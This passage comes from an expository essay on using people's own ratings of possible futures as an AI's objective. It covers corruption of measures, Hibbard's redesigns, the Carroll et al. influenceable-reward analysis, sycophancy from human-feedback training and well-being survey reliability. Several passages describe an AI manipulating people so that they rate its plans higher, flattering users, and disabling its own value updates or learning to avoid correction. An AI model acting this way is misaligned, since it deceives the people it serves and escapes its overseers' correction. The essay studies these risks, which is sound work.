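Hibbard's alternative does not need an official to judge how well other people are doing. Nobody has to certify that Ann's future is worth 0.3 to her, so nobody can be bribed to falsify that number. The alternative also limits how much each dishonest rater can change the result. Suppose a million people rate two plans, and plan A averages 0.60 while plan B averages 0.61. If one person raises their rating of A from 0 to 1, the average rises by one millionth, so at least 10,000 people would have to inflate their ratings to bring A level with B.

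But someone still writes the question, decides whom to ask and runs the software that adds up the answers. An insider with access to that software could single-handedly change the result by adding 0.02 to everyone's rating of A. Counting each person equally doesn't prevent this, just as the formula for *Doing Business* didn't prevent staff from editing its data tables. Hibbard accepts that people may corrupt AI systems deliberately.

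The raters may also come under pressure. *Doing Business* relied partly on information from people in the private sector, and in 2019 the official in charge suspected that Azerbaijan's government had influenced these contributors. An internal check confirmed most of the reforms the contributors had described, but the official still left three of them out. Either the contributors or the people who claim to be correcting them may be dishonest. A government, a company or the AI itself could also try to change how people rate their futures.

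Hibbard's design has another weakness because the ratings come from models of people. If an official falsified the result of an ordinary survey, Ann could still remember her answer. In Hibbard's system, she would not know what rating her model had produced unless someone showed her, and she might not be able to tell a falsified rating from an error in the model.

Self-assessment therefore protects well against biased judges and dishonest individuals, but poorly against whoever operates the system. It still has an advantage over a measure that relies on judges, because both the judges and the operators can corrupt such a measure. Its advantage is much smaller over a rule-based index whose data anyone can inspect.

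### Audits and outside evidence

The Gujarat study also tested a remedy. For a random half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants they inspected then cut their pollution. This is strong evidence that corruption in a judged measure can depend on who hires and pays the judge, which governments can change.

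Statisticians need similar protection from the governments they work for. In an extreme case described by the Becker Friedman Institute, the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results. World Bank staff feared losing their jobs if they refused to alter the data. Such pressure is harder to apply to an independent statistical office with secure funding and a head whom ministers can't easily dismiss.

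Written procedures also help. Some of the changes to *Doing Business* broke only unwritten rules, which made it harder for staff to object. Machen and colleagues recommended adopting formal methods, having people outside the team conduct regular audits, and releasing the underlying data to other researchers.

Audits work only if someone wants accurate figures. Bevan and Hood point out that the politicians who set England's health targets also benefited when the figures improved. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and investigators found evidence that a third of services had altered their records. One sign was a spike in responses recorded at eight minutes, where accurate records would have shown a gradual decline.

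Using several indicators makes some manipulation easier to spot. *Hitting and missing targets* suggests recording how often patients' hearts start beating again after a cardiac arrest, as well as how quickly the ambulance arrives. If arrival times improved but recoveries didn't, the discrepancy should be investigated. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, published in September 2026, recommends adding patients' experience to the health service's routine monitoring. Patients' reports had already proved useful in 2004–05, when official records showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been. Some patients may have misremembered or started counting earlier, but the gap was wide enough to justify an investigation.

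An AI can look for plans that exploit all the indicators in its objective at once, so adding more indicators helps less than keeping some out of the objective and using them only to check the results. But if the AI's designers kept adjusting it until it passed the checks, they would gradually turn those indicators into targets too.

The best defence of objective measures is that people can check a false record against the world. Satellites photograph the lights, and inspectors can go back to a chimney and measure the smoke again. If Ann rates her life 0.3 when she really thinks it is worth 0.6, an auditor can't check her rating directly. Her mood and choices are only indirect evidence of how good her life seems to her.

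This advantage is smaller when an AI is choosing between futures, because nobody can measure what a town's life expectancy would be 20 years into a plan that hasn't begun. Auditors can check the forecast for the chosen plan only after the town has lived with it. With self-assessed utilities, they can run a check before the choice is made, by asking a random sample of people to rate the main options and comparing the answers with the ratings the system has recorded for them. That would catch an operator who had added 0.02 to everyone's rating of plan A, if the sample was large enough and the auditors didn't work for the operator.

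## Can an AI corrupt people's own judgements?

Auditors can catch an operator who alters people's ratings, but they would find it much harder to catch an AI that alters the people before they give their ratings, because every rating would be genuine. Hibbard's earliest proposal for safe AI had this weakness, and he redesigned his system after recognising it.

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that machines should love all humans unconditionally. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as basic emotions, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to it. The more powerful machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and value those too.

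Under this plan, a machine looks at Ann and decides how happy she is without anyone giving a rating, so this is a judged measure. Hibbard saw straight away that a machine that only maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted machines to care for each person as a mother cares for each of her children. He didn't yet see that a machine could also raise its score by changing people who are still alive.

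### Smiles without happiness

In *Magical Categories*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a dispute with Hibbard over this plan. Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligent machine of this kind would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognises human expressions more accurately than any person does, and that tiny pictures wouldn't fool it.

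Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell a tiny picture from a face. The difficulty is what it would count as a smile. Suppose its training photographs show smiles, frowns, cats and boats. Those photographs fit both a concept of "smile" that includes a tiny model of a smiling face and one that excludes it. People exclude the tiny model because they know what they want the machine to do, but that knowledge isn't in the photographs.

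The other half of the objection applies even if the machine recognises smiles perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can make people smile only by pleasing them, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix their faces into permanent smiles.

Soares (2015) explains in *The Value Learning Problem* why it is hard to patch the goal of producing as many signs of happiness as possible. The goal takes no account of the moral worth of whatever produces those signs, so the machine would build huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures. If its designers required real humans, it might drug them, and if they banned drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. After each ban, the machine would look for another method. This is an example of Goodhart's law, but the machine would be far more capable than a hospital manager at finding ways to raise the measure.

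Hibbard's 2008 version of the plan replaced smiles with "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that this didn't help, because the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He noted that the computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already described the general problem, which affects any AI that learns from rewards.

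Soares cites this note as Hibbard's acceptance of the animatronics objection, but Hibbard still called the smiley-face claim an error, though one that no longer mattered. Asking particular people for ratings deals with imitations, since a mechanical figure isn't on the list of people whose ratings count. But it doesn't stop the AI from changing the people on the list, so that failure needs a different remedy.

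### Ann before and Ann after

Hibbard's first formula for self-assessed utilities, equation 7.7, has this problem. In his full notation, Ann's score for a future is u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)). The first bracket specifies the moment at which the AI takes Ann's values, and the second contains the experience she is rating. Both refer to the future z′, so Ann rates that future as the person she would be in it.

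Suppose an AI can either build a clinic or put a drug in the water that makes people delighted with everything. Ann would rate the clinic at 0.7 both now and later. The drug horrifies her now, but after taking it she would give her life the highest possible rating.

| Who rates | Clinic | Drug | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann as she would be afterwards | 0.7 | 1.0 | Drug |
| Ann as she is now | 0.7 | 0.1 | Clinic |

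Hibbard's repair is to change the first bracket so that it refers to the present. The calculation then has five steps:

1. Equation 7.9 gives the rating that Ann, in a present state z, would give the future z′ after her virtual visit.
2. The AI can't be certain of Ann's present state, because the record of what it has observed may fit several. Equation 7.10 averages over them: u_d(h)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_d(z)(h_d(z′)), where h is the record up to the time of rating and q is the AI's model of the world. If Ann is 75 per cent likely to be in a state where she rates the clinic at 0.8, and otherwise rates it at 0.4, her score is 0.7.
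3. Equation 7.11 averages the scores of everyone on the list.
4. The AI is also unsure exactly how the future would turn out, so equation 7.12 averages over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.
5. Equation 7.13 sets the time of rating to the end of the record from which the AI learned its model.

The last step removes the incentive, because that record is already complete and nothing the AI does afterwards can change the judgements in it. The AI can still change Ann, but it gains nothing if she is later delighted, and it loses if present-day Ann dislikes the idea of becoming that person.

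This protection depends on Ann noticing the change. Because she visits only the end of each future, she might see cheerful people in a pleasant town and not discover that a drug had made them cheerful. An AI that compared enough plans could choose one whose results look good on a short visit, even though it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

### The price of listening to the present

An AI that always used today's ratings would eventually serve the values of people long dead. One built in 1850 and never updated would still be planning for a population that mostly opposed votes for women. Hibbard says people would regard this as a catastrophe, because their values will change as they become richer, better educated and more intelligent. He therefore wants the AI to relearn everyone's values periodically, perhaps at every time step.

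The designers have to build this updating into the AI, because the AI might calculate that updating leads to a worse outcome. Suppose Ann now rates a quiet village at 0.8 and a busy town at 0.3, but in ten years she will prefer the town. If the AI relearns her values, it will build the town, which is worth only 0.3 by today's ratings. By those ratings, it would do better to switch off the updates and build the village, which is worth 0.8.

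Hibbard recognises that an AI might corrupt people's judgements, and calls this an inconsistency between the AI's utility function and its definition. Soares describes the same danger in an AI that mistakenly values animatronic figures. If the AI could predict that further training would correct the mistake, it might remove the part of itself that learns. Soares wanted designs in which such actions would score badly, but didn't know of a complete design.

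In the 2012 paper that introduced the repair, Hibbard accepted that letting the AI's values change could be risky, and he did not prove that the AI would avoid every unintended behaviour. In the book he argues that leaving the AI with values very different from those of the people it serves would be riskier.

### Does relearning bring the problem back?

At least in Hibbard's equations, updating the ratings doesn't give the AI a reason to make Ann easier to please before the next update, because at each step it plans as though today's ratings would apply for ever. A more sophisticated AI that foresaw the update might have the opposite incentive, to stop Ann from changing her mind. If education would lead her to prefer the town, an AI designed to satisfy her present ratings could protect the village by discouraging her from studying.

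Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, analyse such cases mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In the standard model of an AI's decisions, one fixed reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues add a "cognitive state" for the person, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

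In one of their examples, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob initially scores being shown the theories at −100 each time, but once he believes them, he scores it at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, showing him the theories over three steps totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him is its best policy. If it uses only Bob's initial scores, it leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a believer when the AI learned his values, it keeps him one, and would convert him again if he lost his belief.

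Another example, adapted from Parfit, involves Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, though an AI could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. Here the AI does harm by following his initial values. This table gives the best policy in each case under five of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare:

| Whose scores count | Bob, who does not yet believe | Derek, who is not yet a poet |
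|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| The person at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| The person at the end, looking back | Convert him | Push him into poetry, but stop just before the end |
| The person as he would have become without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Every version of the person must find the policy at least as good as no AI | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

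Hibbard's first formula resembles the rule that relies on the person's judgement at each moment, and his repair resembles the rule that relies on their judgement at the start. Derek's case shows that the repair can still lead an AI to change someone for the worse. The AI alters his values only as a side effect of giving him what he wants.

Relearning would help Derek, because the AI would find out at the next update that he is miserable, but it would not help Bob if he had become a believer before then. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may fail in this way, because a person whose values an AI has entrenched may ask for more of the same.

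Values can also drift through a series of steps that the person approves, even if the AI never gains anything from changing them. Suppose Ann talks to an AI companion for an hour a day. She rates a future with one hour at 0.60, one with two hours at 0.62 and one with eight hours at 0.20. The AI arranges two hours. By the next update of her ratings, she has got used to that and slightly prefers three. If every update adds another hour, after six of them she spends eight hours a day with the companion and is content, though she originally rated that future at only 0.20.

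If the companion were a piano, many people would say that Ann had found her vocation. Carroll and colleagues make this point with Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise when she is tired but is glad of the nudges when she has more energy. They give her case the same scores as Bob's. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, so no rule based only on the scores can give both answers.

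Under the rule in the last row of the table, the AI avoids anything that any version of the person would consider harmful. This would allow the clinic and forbid the drug. But it would also forbid changes that one version would object to and another would be grateful for, so it often requires the AI to do nothing. That would be a poor rule for a teacher or a therapist, whose work is largely to change people.

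These examples are deliberately simple, and in all of them the AI knows exactly how each version of the person would score its actions. Better knowledge of people therefore wouldn't remove the difficulty, because somebody would still have to decide which changes are legitimate. Relearning doesn't let Hibbard avoid that judgement, but it does ensure that people who come to dislike the AI's plans can have some effect on them.

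### Rewarding an AI for approval

Developers already train AI models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and choose the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. This is only a partial test of Hibbard's idea, because people are judging answers rather than how well their lives are going. But it shows what can happen when an AI is trained on people's approval and can affect what they approve of.

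Carroll and colleagues compare this kind of training to rating by the person as they are at the end, because people judge an answer after reading it. Training can therefore reward a model for winning them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts. This can happen without the model intending it, because training will produce more flattering answers if they win more comparisons.

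In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signals that limited flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) cites the withdrawal as evidence that the industry now recognises sycophancy as a problem.

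The researchers also ran three studies of how people perceive sycophancy, in which 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings suggested that sycophancy has three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants who found a chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic. They liked excitement, disliked obsequiousness and had mixed views of uncritical agreement. Training a chatbot on such people's approval might therefore remove the crudest flattery but leave the kinds they mistake for warmth.

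Myra Cheng and colleagues had earlier compared language models' answers to personal questions with people's answers, using sources such as a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. According to Rehani and colleagues, the models did substantially more than people of all five kinds of face-saving behaviour the study measured, such as siding with the person telling the story.

Cheng's team then found, in a 2026 paper in *Science*, that sycophantic models made people less willing to behave considerately towards others and more dependent on the AI. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that even one conversation can make people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But in that paper's own experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI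 did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI did. The harm found may depend on the kind of AI used for comparison, since a neutral AI doesn't actively challenge the user as some others do.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues' main contribution is an experiment that followed people for longer. They recruited 1,400 US adults, representative of the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a control group with no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about problems such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. All three AIs were the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions.

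After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic AI felt better and more understood, and found the advice more helpful, than people who used either of the other AIs. An AI trained to maximise these ratings would learn to be sycophantic. The wider results were less favourable. This table compares the sycophantic AI with the neutral one. The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread between people, and a value of 0.2 is small.

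| Outcome | Result with the sycophantic AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | Smaller, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | Lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | −0.08 |
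| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference | 0.06 |

Of the experiment's four main outcomes, only the preference for human advice showed a clear effect. The researchers had planned to examine social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating. They found no difference in people's general mood between the three AIs. The conversations covered topics where uncritical agreement could do harm, which probably made the effects larger than in ordinary use. On the other hand, people use chatbots for much longer than three weeks, and the AI in the experiment kept no memory of earlier conversations.

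The fall in social satisfaction matters most for self-assessed utilities. People with the sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as before and felt about as well understood by them, yet rated their social lives lower. People with the neutral AI felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. This gap was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic AI, and the researchers' statistical analysis suggests that the smaller gap accounted for about 41 per cent of the fall in satisfaction. Friends may have seemed less satisfying because the AI had raised the standard of comparison.

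An AI built to agree with people had shifted their judgement of something outside the conversation, and they had no obvious way to notice. Some may have had undemanding standards before and were now judging their friends more accurately, but no one had tried to help them do this. A planner that collected ratings before and after the three weeks would have received slightly different answers about much the same social lives.

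In a separate study of 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that those who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it (an effect of 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26). Both effects are small, but they would tend to keep people returning to the AI.

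Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the most popular, chosen by 54.6 per cent. These people mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other styles to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

### Asking again later

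In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Immediate approval would remain the goal for work such as coding and summarising, where people can usually judge the result at once.

In the new mode, users would choose whether the AI acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. When the AI disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could always overrule it. Days or weeks later, the company would ask willing users about outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. At first it would use the answers to evaluate the AI, and it would train the AI on them only if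 they proved to be a valid guide.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking an AI whether an unresponsive love interest really likes them. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but hearing it for weeks can stop the person from facing the situation. Training on single answers would never penalise this repetition, though training that asks people later about regret might.

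Anderson and colleagues discuss the objections that follow-up questions could invade people's privacy and that the answers would be sparse and unreliable. They reply that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. They want the follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. They also accept that coaching can become paternalistic even when users have opted in, because labels and default settings still steer people's choices.

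In the experiment with three unlabelled styles, most people chose the flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough. But their volunteers had only three short exchanges with each AI and didn't know what it was designed to do. Someone choosing a mode labelled "coach" at the start of a difficult year might decide differently. The results count more against relying on users to recognise sycophancy than against letting them ask for a different style.

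Later regret is still a subjective measure, because the person decides whether they regret something. Some of the other signals that Anderson and colleagues suggest aren't subjective. For example, whether a person's beliefs have become more accurate can be checked against facts. They also propose scoring individual replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's point of view. That would be a judged measure, which raises the usual questions about who chose the features.

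A delay reduces the reward for flattery that soon wears off, but it also gives the AI more time to influence the eventual rating. Suppose Ann is the one asking about the love interest, and the AI has three ways to respond:

| The AI's approach | Ann's rating today | Ann's rating after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Reassure her | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Help her face the evidence | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reassure her and gradually persuade her that waiting is romantic | 0.9 | 0.9 |

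If the AI could only reassure the person or be honest, reassurance would get the higher rating today and honesty the higher rating later. Once it can also manipulate them, manipulation gets the highest later rating. Carroll and colleagues call retrospective rating a "carte blanche" for influence, since the person's earlier views don't count. In their example, Alice asks an AI to help her eat healthily. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up happily eating fast food. She has no regrets, much as people who have adapted to deprivation may not complain about it.

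Derek's case shows that the timing of the question matters too. Under retrospective rating, the AI's best policy is to keep him writing poetry that he hates and let him stop just before he gives his rating. By then he is ambitious again and approves of all the poetry he has written. A company that always asked about regret after 30 days would create a milder version of this incentive. Asking at random times would make the measure harder to exploit.

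Delayed ratings therefore work best when the AI has little chance to affect people between the conversation and the follow-up. They suit a chatbot that someone consults once about a job offer better than a companion they talk to every evening. They also can't solve the problem for Hibbard's planner, which has to compare futures before any of them has happened. It could predict Ann's regret only by using a model of her as she would be afterwards. That would be a return to equation 7.7, and would restore the incentive to change her that Hibbard had removed.

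One remedy is to have Ann write down what she hopes for, such as knowing where she stands by the end of the month, before she talks to the AI. Later she would say whether that had happened and whether she was glad of the advice. The AI could still influence her answers, but it couldn't replace her original aim without her noticing. For more serious decisions, designers could require Ann's approval both before and after. This would rule out the third approach in the table if she saw an honest account of it beforehand. It would also rule out some changes she would come to be grateful for, so she should be free to waive the requirement.

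Companies can also look for influence by comparing groups of users. No participant in the three-week experiment could have known that the AI had lowered their rating of their social life by about 0.2 points. The researchers found the difference because they had assigned people to the AIs at random. A company could routinely give some consenting users a different version of its AI and have an independent body ask both groups about their lives, including parts the AI never discusses. If the answers diverged, at least one version would be affecting people's judgements. Users could then learn about the effect and decide whether they wanted it.

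## How accurate are people's ratings, and an AI's predictions of them?

An AI may get inaccurate ratings even if it never influences anyone's judgement. Ann may misjudge her current life or what a different future would be like for her, and the AI may mispredict her answer. Hibbard's design is open to all of these errors because it asks a model of present-day Ann about a future she has never lived. He expects averaging over many people to filter out their inconsistencies.

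### Asking the same question twice

Most people's lives change little in two weeks, so a good measure of life satisfaction should give similar results when researchers repeat it after that time. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, tried this with 229 women and found a correlation of 0.59 between the two answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict it. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports somewhat higher correlations, about 0.67 for single questions and 0.80 for a scale that combines five, from an American panel whose members answered again after an average of 27 days.

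Some of the instability could reflect real changes in people's lives. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, describes a test that left little time for such changes. People rated their lives at the beginning and end of a one-hour interview, and the two ratings had a correlation of only 0.62. Both ratings matched the same people's ratings from earlier years about equally well, so the questions in between had not distorted the second one, and most of the difference was probably noise.

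Any one person's ratings contain a lot of noise. If answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumed figure) and a reliability of 0.67, the typical random error is 2 × √(1 − 0.67), or about 1.1 points. That is 0.11 on Hibbard's scale, which is more than the gap between many pairs of plans. An AI working for Ann alone shouldn't put much weight on a single pair of answers like 0.60 and 0.65.

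Consistent answers could still be wrong. Psychologists cannot measure satisfaction directly, so they check whether ratings correlate with things that should be related to it. Lucas cites a meta-analysis in which people's ratings of their own well-being correlated at 0.42 with ratings by others who knew them, and research in which low life satisfaction predicted suicidal behaviour.

### Moods, sunshine and politics

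The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published the best-known challenge to life-satisfaction ratings in 1983. They suspected that people asked about their lives use their current mood as a shortcut instead of reviewing their whole lives. In one study they had people write about a happy or an unhappy event, and in another they contacted people on days with pleasant or unpleasant weather. Those in the better mood reported much higher life satisfaction. The difference disappeared when the researchers pointed out the source of the mood, apparently because people then stopped treating it as evidence about their lives.

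Lucas reports that experiments of this kind averaged only 11 people per group. Their effects on life satisfaction were 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, as large as the effects such procedures usually have on mood itself. That is suspicious, because only part of a change in mood should carry over to life satisfaction. When he and his colleagues ran nine replications with five to ten times as many people, the average effect was about 0.15 standard deviations.

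Studies disagree about whether the weather affects people's ratings of their life satisfaction. One study of almost a million Americans found no systematic effect. But *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a Chinese study that matched interviews with nearly 30,000 people to the sunshine in their county that day. Satisfaction rose slightly with each extra band of sunshine hours. Sunshine after the interview did not predict satisfaction, which makes it less likely that sunny places or seasons explain the result. The weather probably does have a small effect in some populations.

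Asking people about politics can lower their ratings more than cloudy weather does. The economist Angus Deaton found that Americans reported moderately lower life satisfaction when the interviewer had just asked them about politics. A neutral question that turned their attention back to their own lives removed the effect. If an AI showed people a possible future, they might rate it lower for the same reason if they saw its politics before its home life, so the order would need testing.

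### Does everyone's 7 mean the same?

Two people with equally good lives may choose different numbers because one of them avoids the ends of the scale. Researchers can look for such habits by asking everyone to rate the same thing. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) had 300 people in the UK rate the lives of five imaginary characters. One loves their job, family and sport, and another is physically unable to work and always lonely. If Ann gives the lonely character a 4 and Ben gives a 2, Ann's 6 for her own life may be roughly equivalent to a 4 from Ben. The comparison is imperfect, since Ann and Ben may imagine the character differently.

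*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), by Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues, describes a larger study of the same kind with about 3,350 Americans. They found substantial differences in how people use scales, which varied with demographic characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed some standard results about who is better off.

This matters more to a statistician comparing countries than to an AI comparing plans. If Ann adds 0.1 to every rating, the difference between her ratings of two plans stays the same. A habit of spreading answers widely does affect the choice, because it gives a person more influence on the average.

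Bond and Lang (2019) make a more radical objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. Suppose ten people in each of two towns describe themselves:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northby | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Southby | 4 | 2 | 4 |

If the three answers count as 0, 1 and 2, Northby has the higher average, 1.1 to Southby's 1.0. If the step up to "very happy" is three times as big as the step below it, the answers count as 0, 1 and 4, and Southby has the higher average, 1.8 to 1.7. Nothing in the survey shows which spacing is right. Bond and Lang reversed the standard results on nine prominent topics in happiness research, using transformations of the scale that they considered plausible.

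Some economists reply that researchers should compare medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. This keeps some of the statistics usable, but it doesn't help Hibbard's design, which needs averages.

Ratings can also be tested against what people do later. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed about 700,000 people in Germany, the UK and Australia for decades. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the researchers checked whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital in the following year. The lower the rating, the more likely they were to do so. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the rating alone predicted the action better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, employment and family size. The margin was small in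 several of those 9, and the comparison for hospital visits left out objective facts about health.

The relationship was also roughly linear, so a step from 3 to 4 went with about the same change in behaviour as a step from 7 to 8. This is some evidence against very uneven spacing between points on the scale, though Bond and Lang could answer that equal changes in behaviour needn't reflect equal changes in happiness. The ratings are therefore informative, but their spacing remains partly an assumption.

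### Rating a life one has not lived

The AI needs ratings of possible futures, but people's forecasts of their own feelings are often considered inaccurate. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied a permanent post. Their forecasts for the two outcomes differed by about two and a half points on a seven-point scale. Among former assistant professors who had already received a decision, those who got the post and those who didn't differed in happiness by only about half a point.

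One cause seems to be that people think about the event and forget the rest of their lives. In *Focalism* (2000), Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues asked American students how they would feel in the days after their college football team won or lost. Students who first wrote down what else they would be doing on those days made less extreme forecasts.

Later work suggests the problem is somewhat smaller than it first appeared. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that in many experiments, researchers asked people to forecast how they would feel about an event, but later asked how they felt in general. When the questions matched, the forecasts were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* that people also overestimate their reactions in studies without this flaw. Both sides may be partly right, but a planner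 needs to know how Ann's life as a whole would go, which people seem to predict badly.

*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2019) also provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It used a German survey to compare how satisfied people expected to be in five years with how satisfied the same people reported being five years later. People who had recently married, lost a spouse, lost a job or become disabled made systematic errors in their forecasts, at least partly because they hadn't foreseen how far they would get used to the change.

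Hibbard's virtual visit might correct the football fans' mistake, but it is too short for anyone to get used to a new life. Other people's ratings might help more than a more vivid tour would. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a man. Women who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him predicted more accurately than women who had seen his photograph and profile. The experiment was small and the stakes were low, but it suggests that Ann should learn how people who already live in a similar way rate their lives, in addition to making the virtual visit.

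### Satisfaction and choice

Even accurate forecasts of satisfaction might not be what the AI needs, since people sometimes choose the option they expect to be less satisfying. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* One question compared a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one paying $140,000 that allowed six. People said which job would make them happier and which they would take. Across all the questions, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time, but agreement ranged from under 50 to over 95 per cent depending on the question and group. Where the answers differed, people's concern for things like purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped to explain the choice.

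A later survey, *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), estimated how much people care about each of these things. In it, 3,358 Americans rated aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then chose between small improvements (or small losses) starting from their own ratings. For example, someone who rated their family's happiness at 58 might choose between raising it to 62 and raising some other aspect by a few points. The survey collected over a million choices covering 126 aspects.

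People put the highest value on an extra point of family well-being, financial security and health. A point on "your children's health" was worth 67 times as much as a point on the average aspect, while a point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average. Status and global public goods came near the bottom. The choices were hypothetical and the sample wasn't representative. People may also want to look like good parents, but Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the social desirability of an aspect explains only 15 per cent of the variation in these values.

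A designer who asks "how satisfied would you be?" may therefore leave out much of what would matter to people when they choose. Hibbard avoids this by asking more broadly for a value, but the answers then mix in concern for other people.

A satisfaction score is also not necessarily a utility. Cooper and colleagues also had people choose between guaranteed outcomes and gambles, and most were averse to risk. Suppose Ann rates three futures at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An AI that treats these ratings as utilities would value a coin toss between the worst and best futures exactly as much as a guarantee of the middle one. If Ann would much rather have the guarantee, her ratings are the wrong utilities for the AI to use, even if they measure her satisfaction perfectly.

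### GPT-5.4 chooses between lives

Hibbard's AI would get all of these answers from models of people. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this so far in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They gave about 2,900 Americans and GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, the same pairs of life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They weighted the human answers to match the adult population.

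Each story runs from birth to death in a few paragraphs. A sample story is about a folk musician from Knoxville who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers started with 28 basic stories and randomly varied the person's income, age at death (60 to 90) and year of birth, sometimes adding a sentence about hardship at work or good health. They ran the model before publishing the human results, so it couldn't have learned the answers from the study.

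The model could either answer at once or reason first. The last two rows of the table set the human value at 1.

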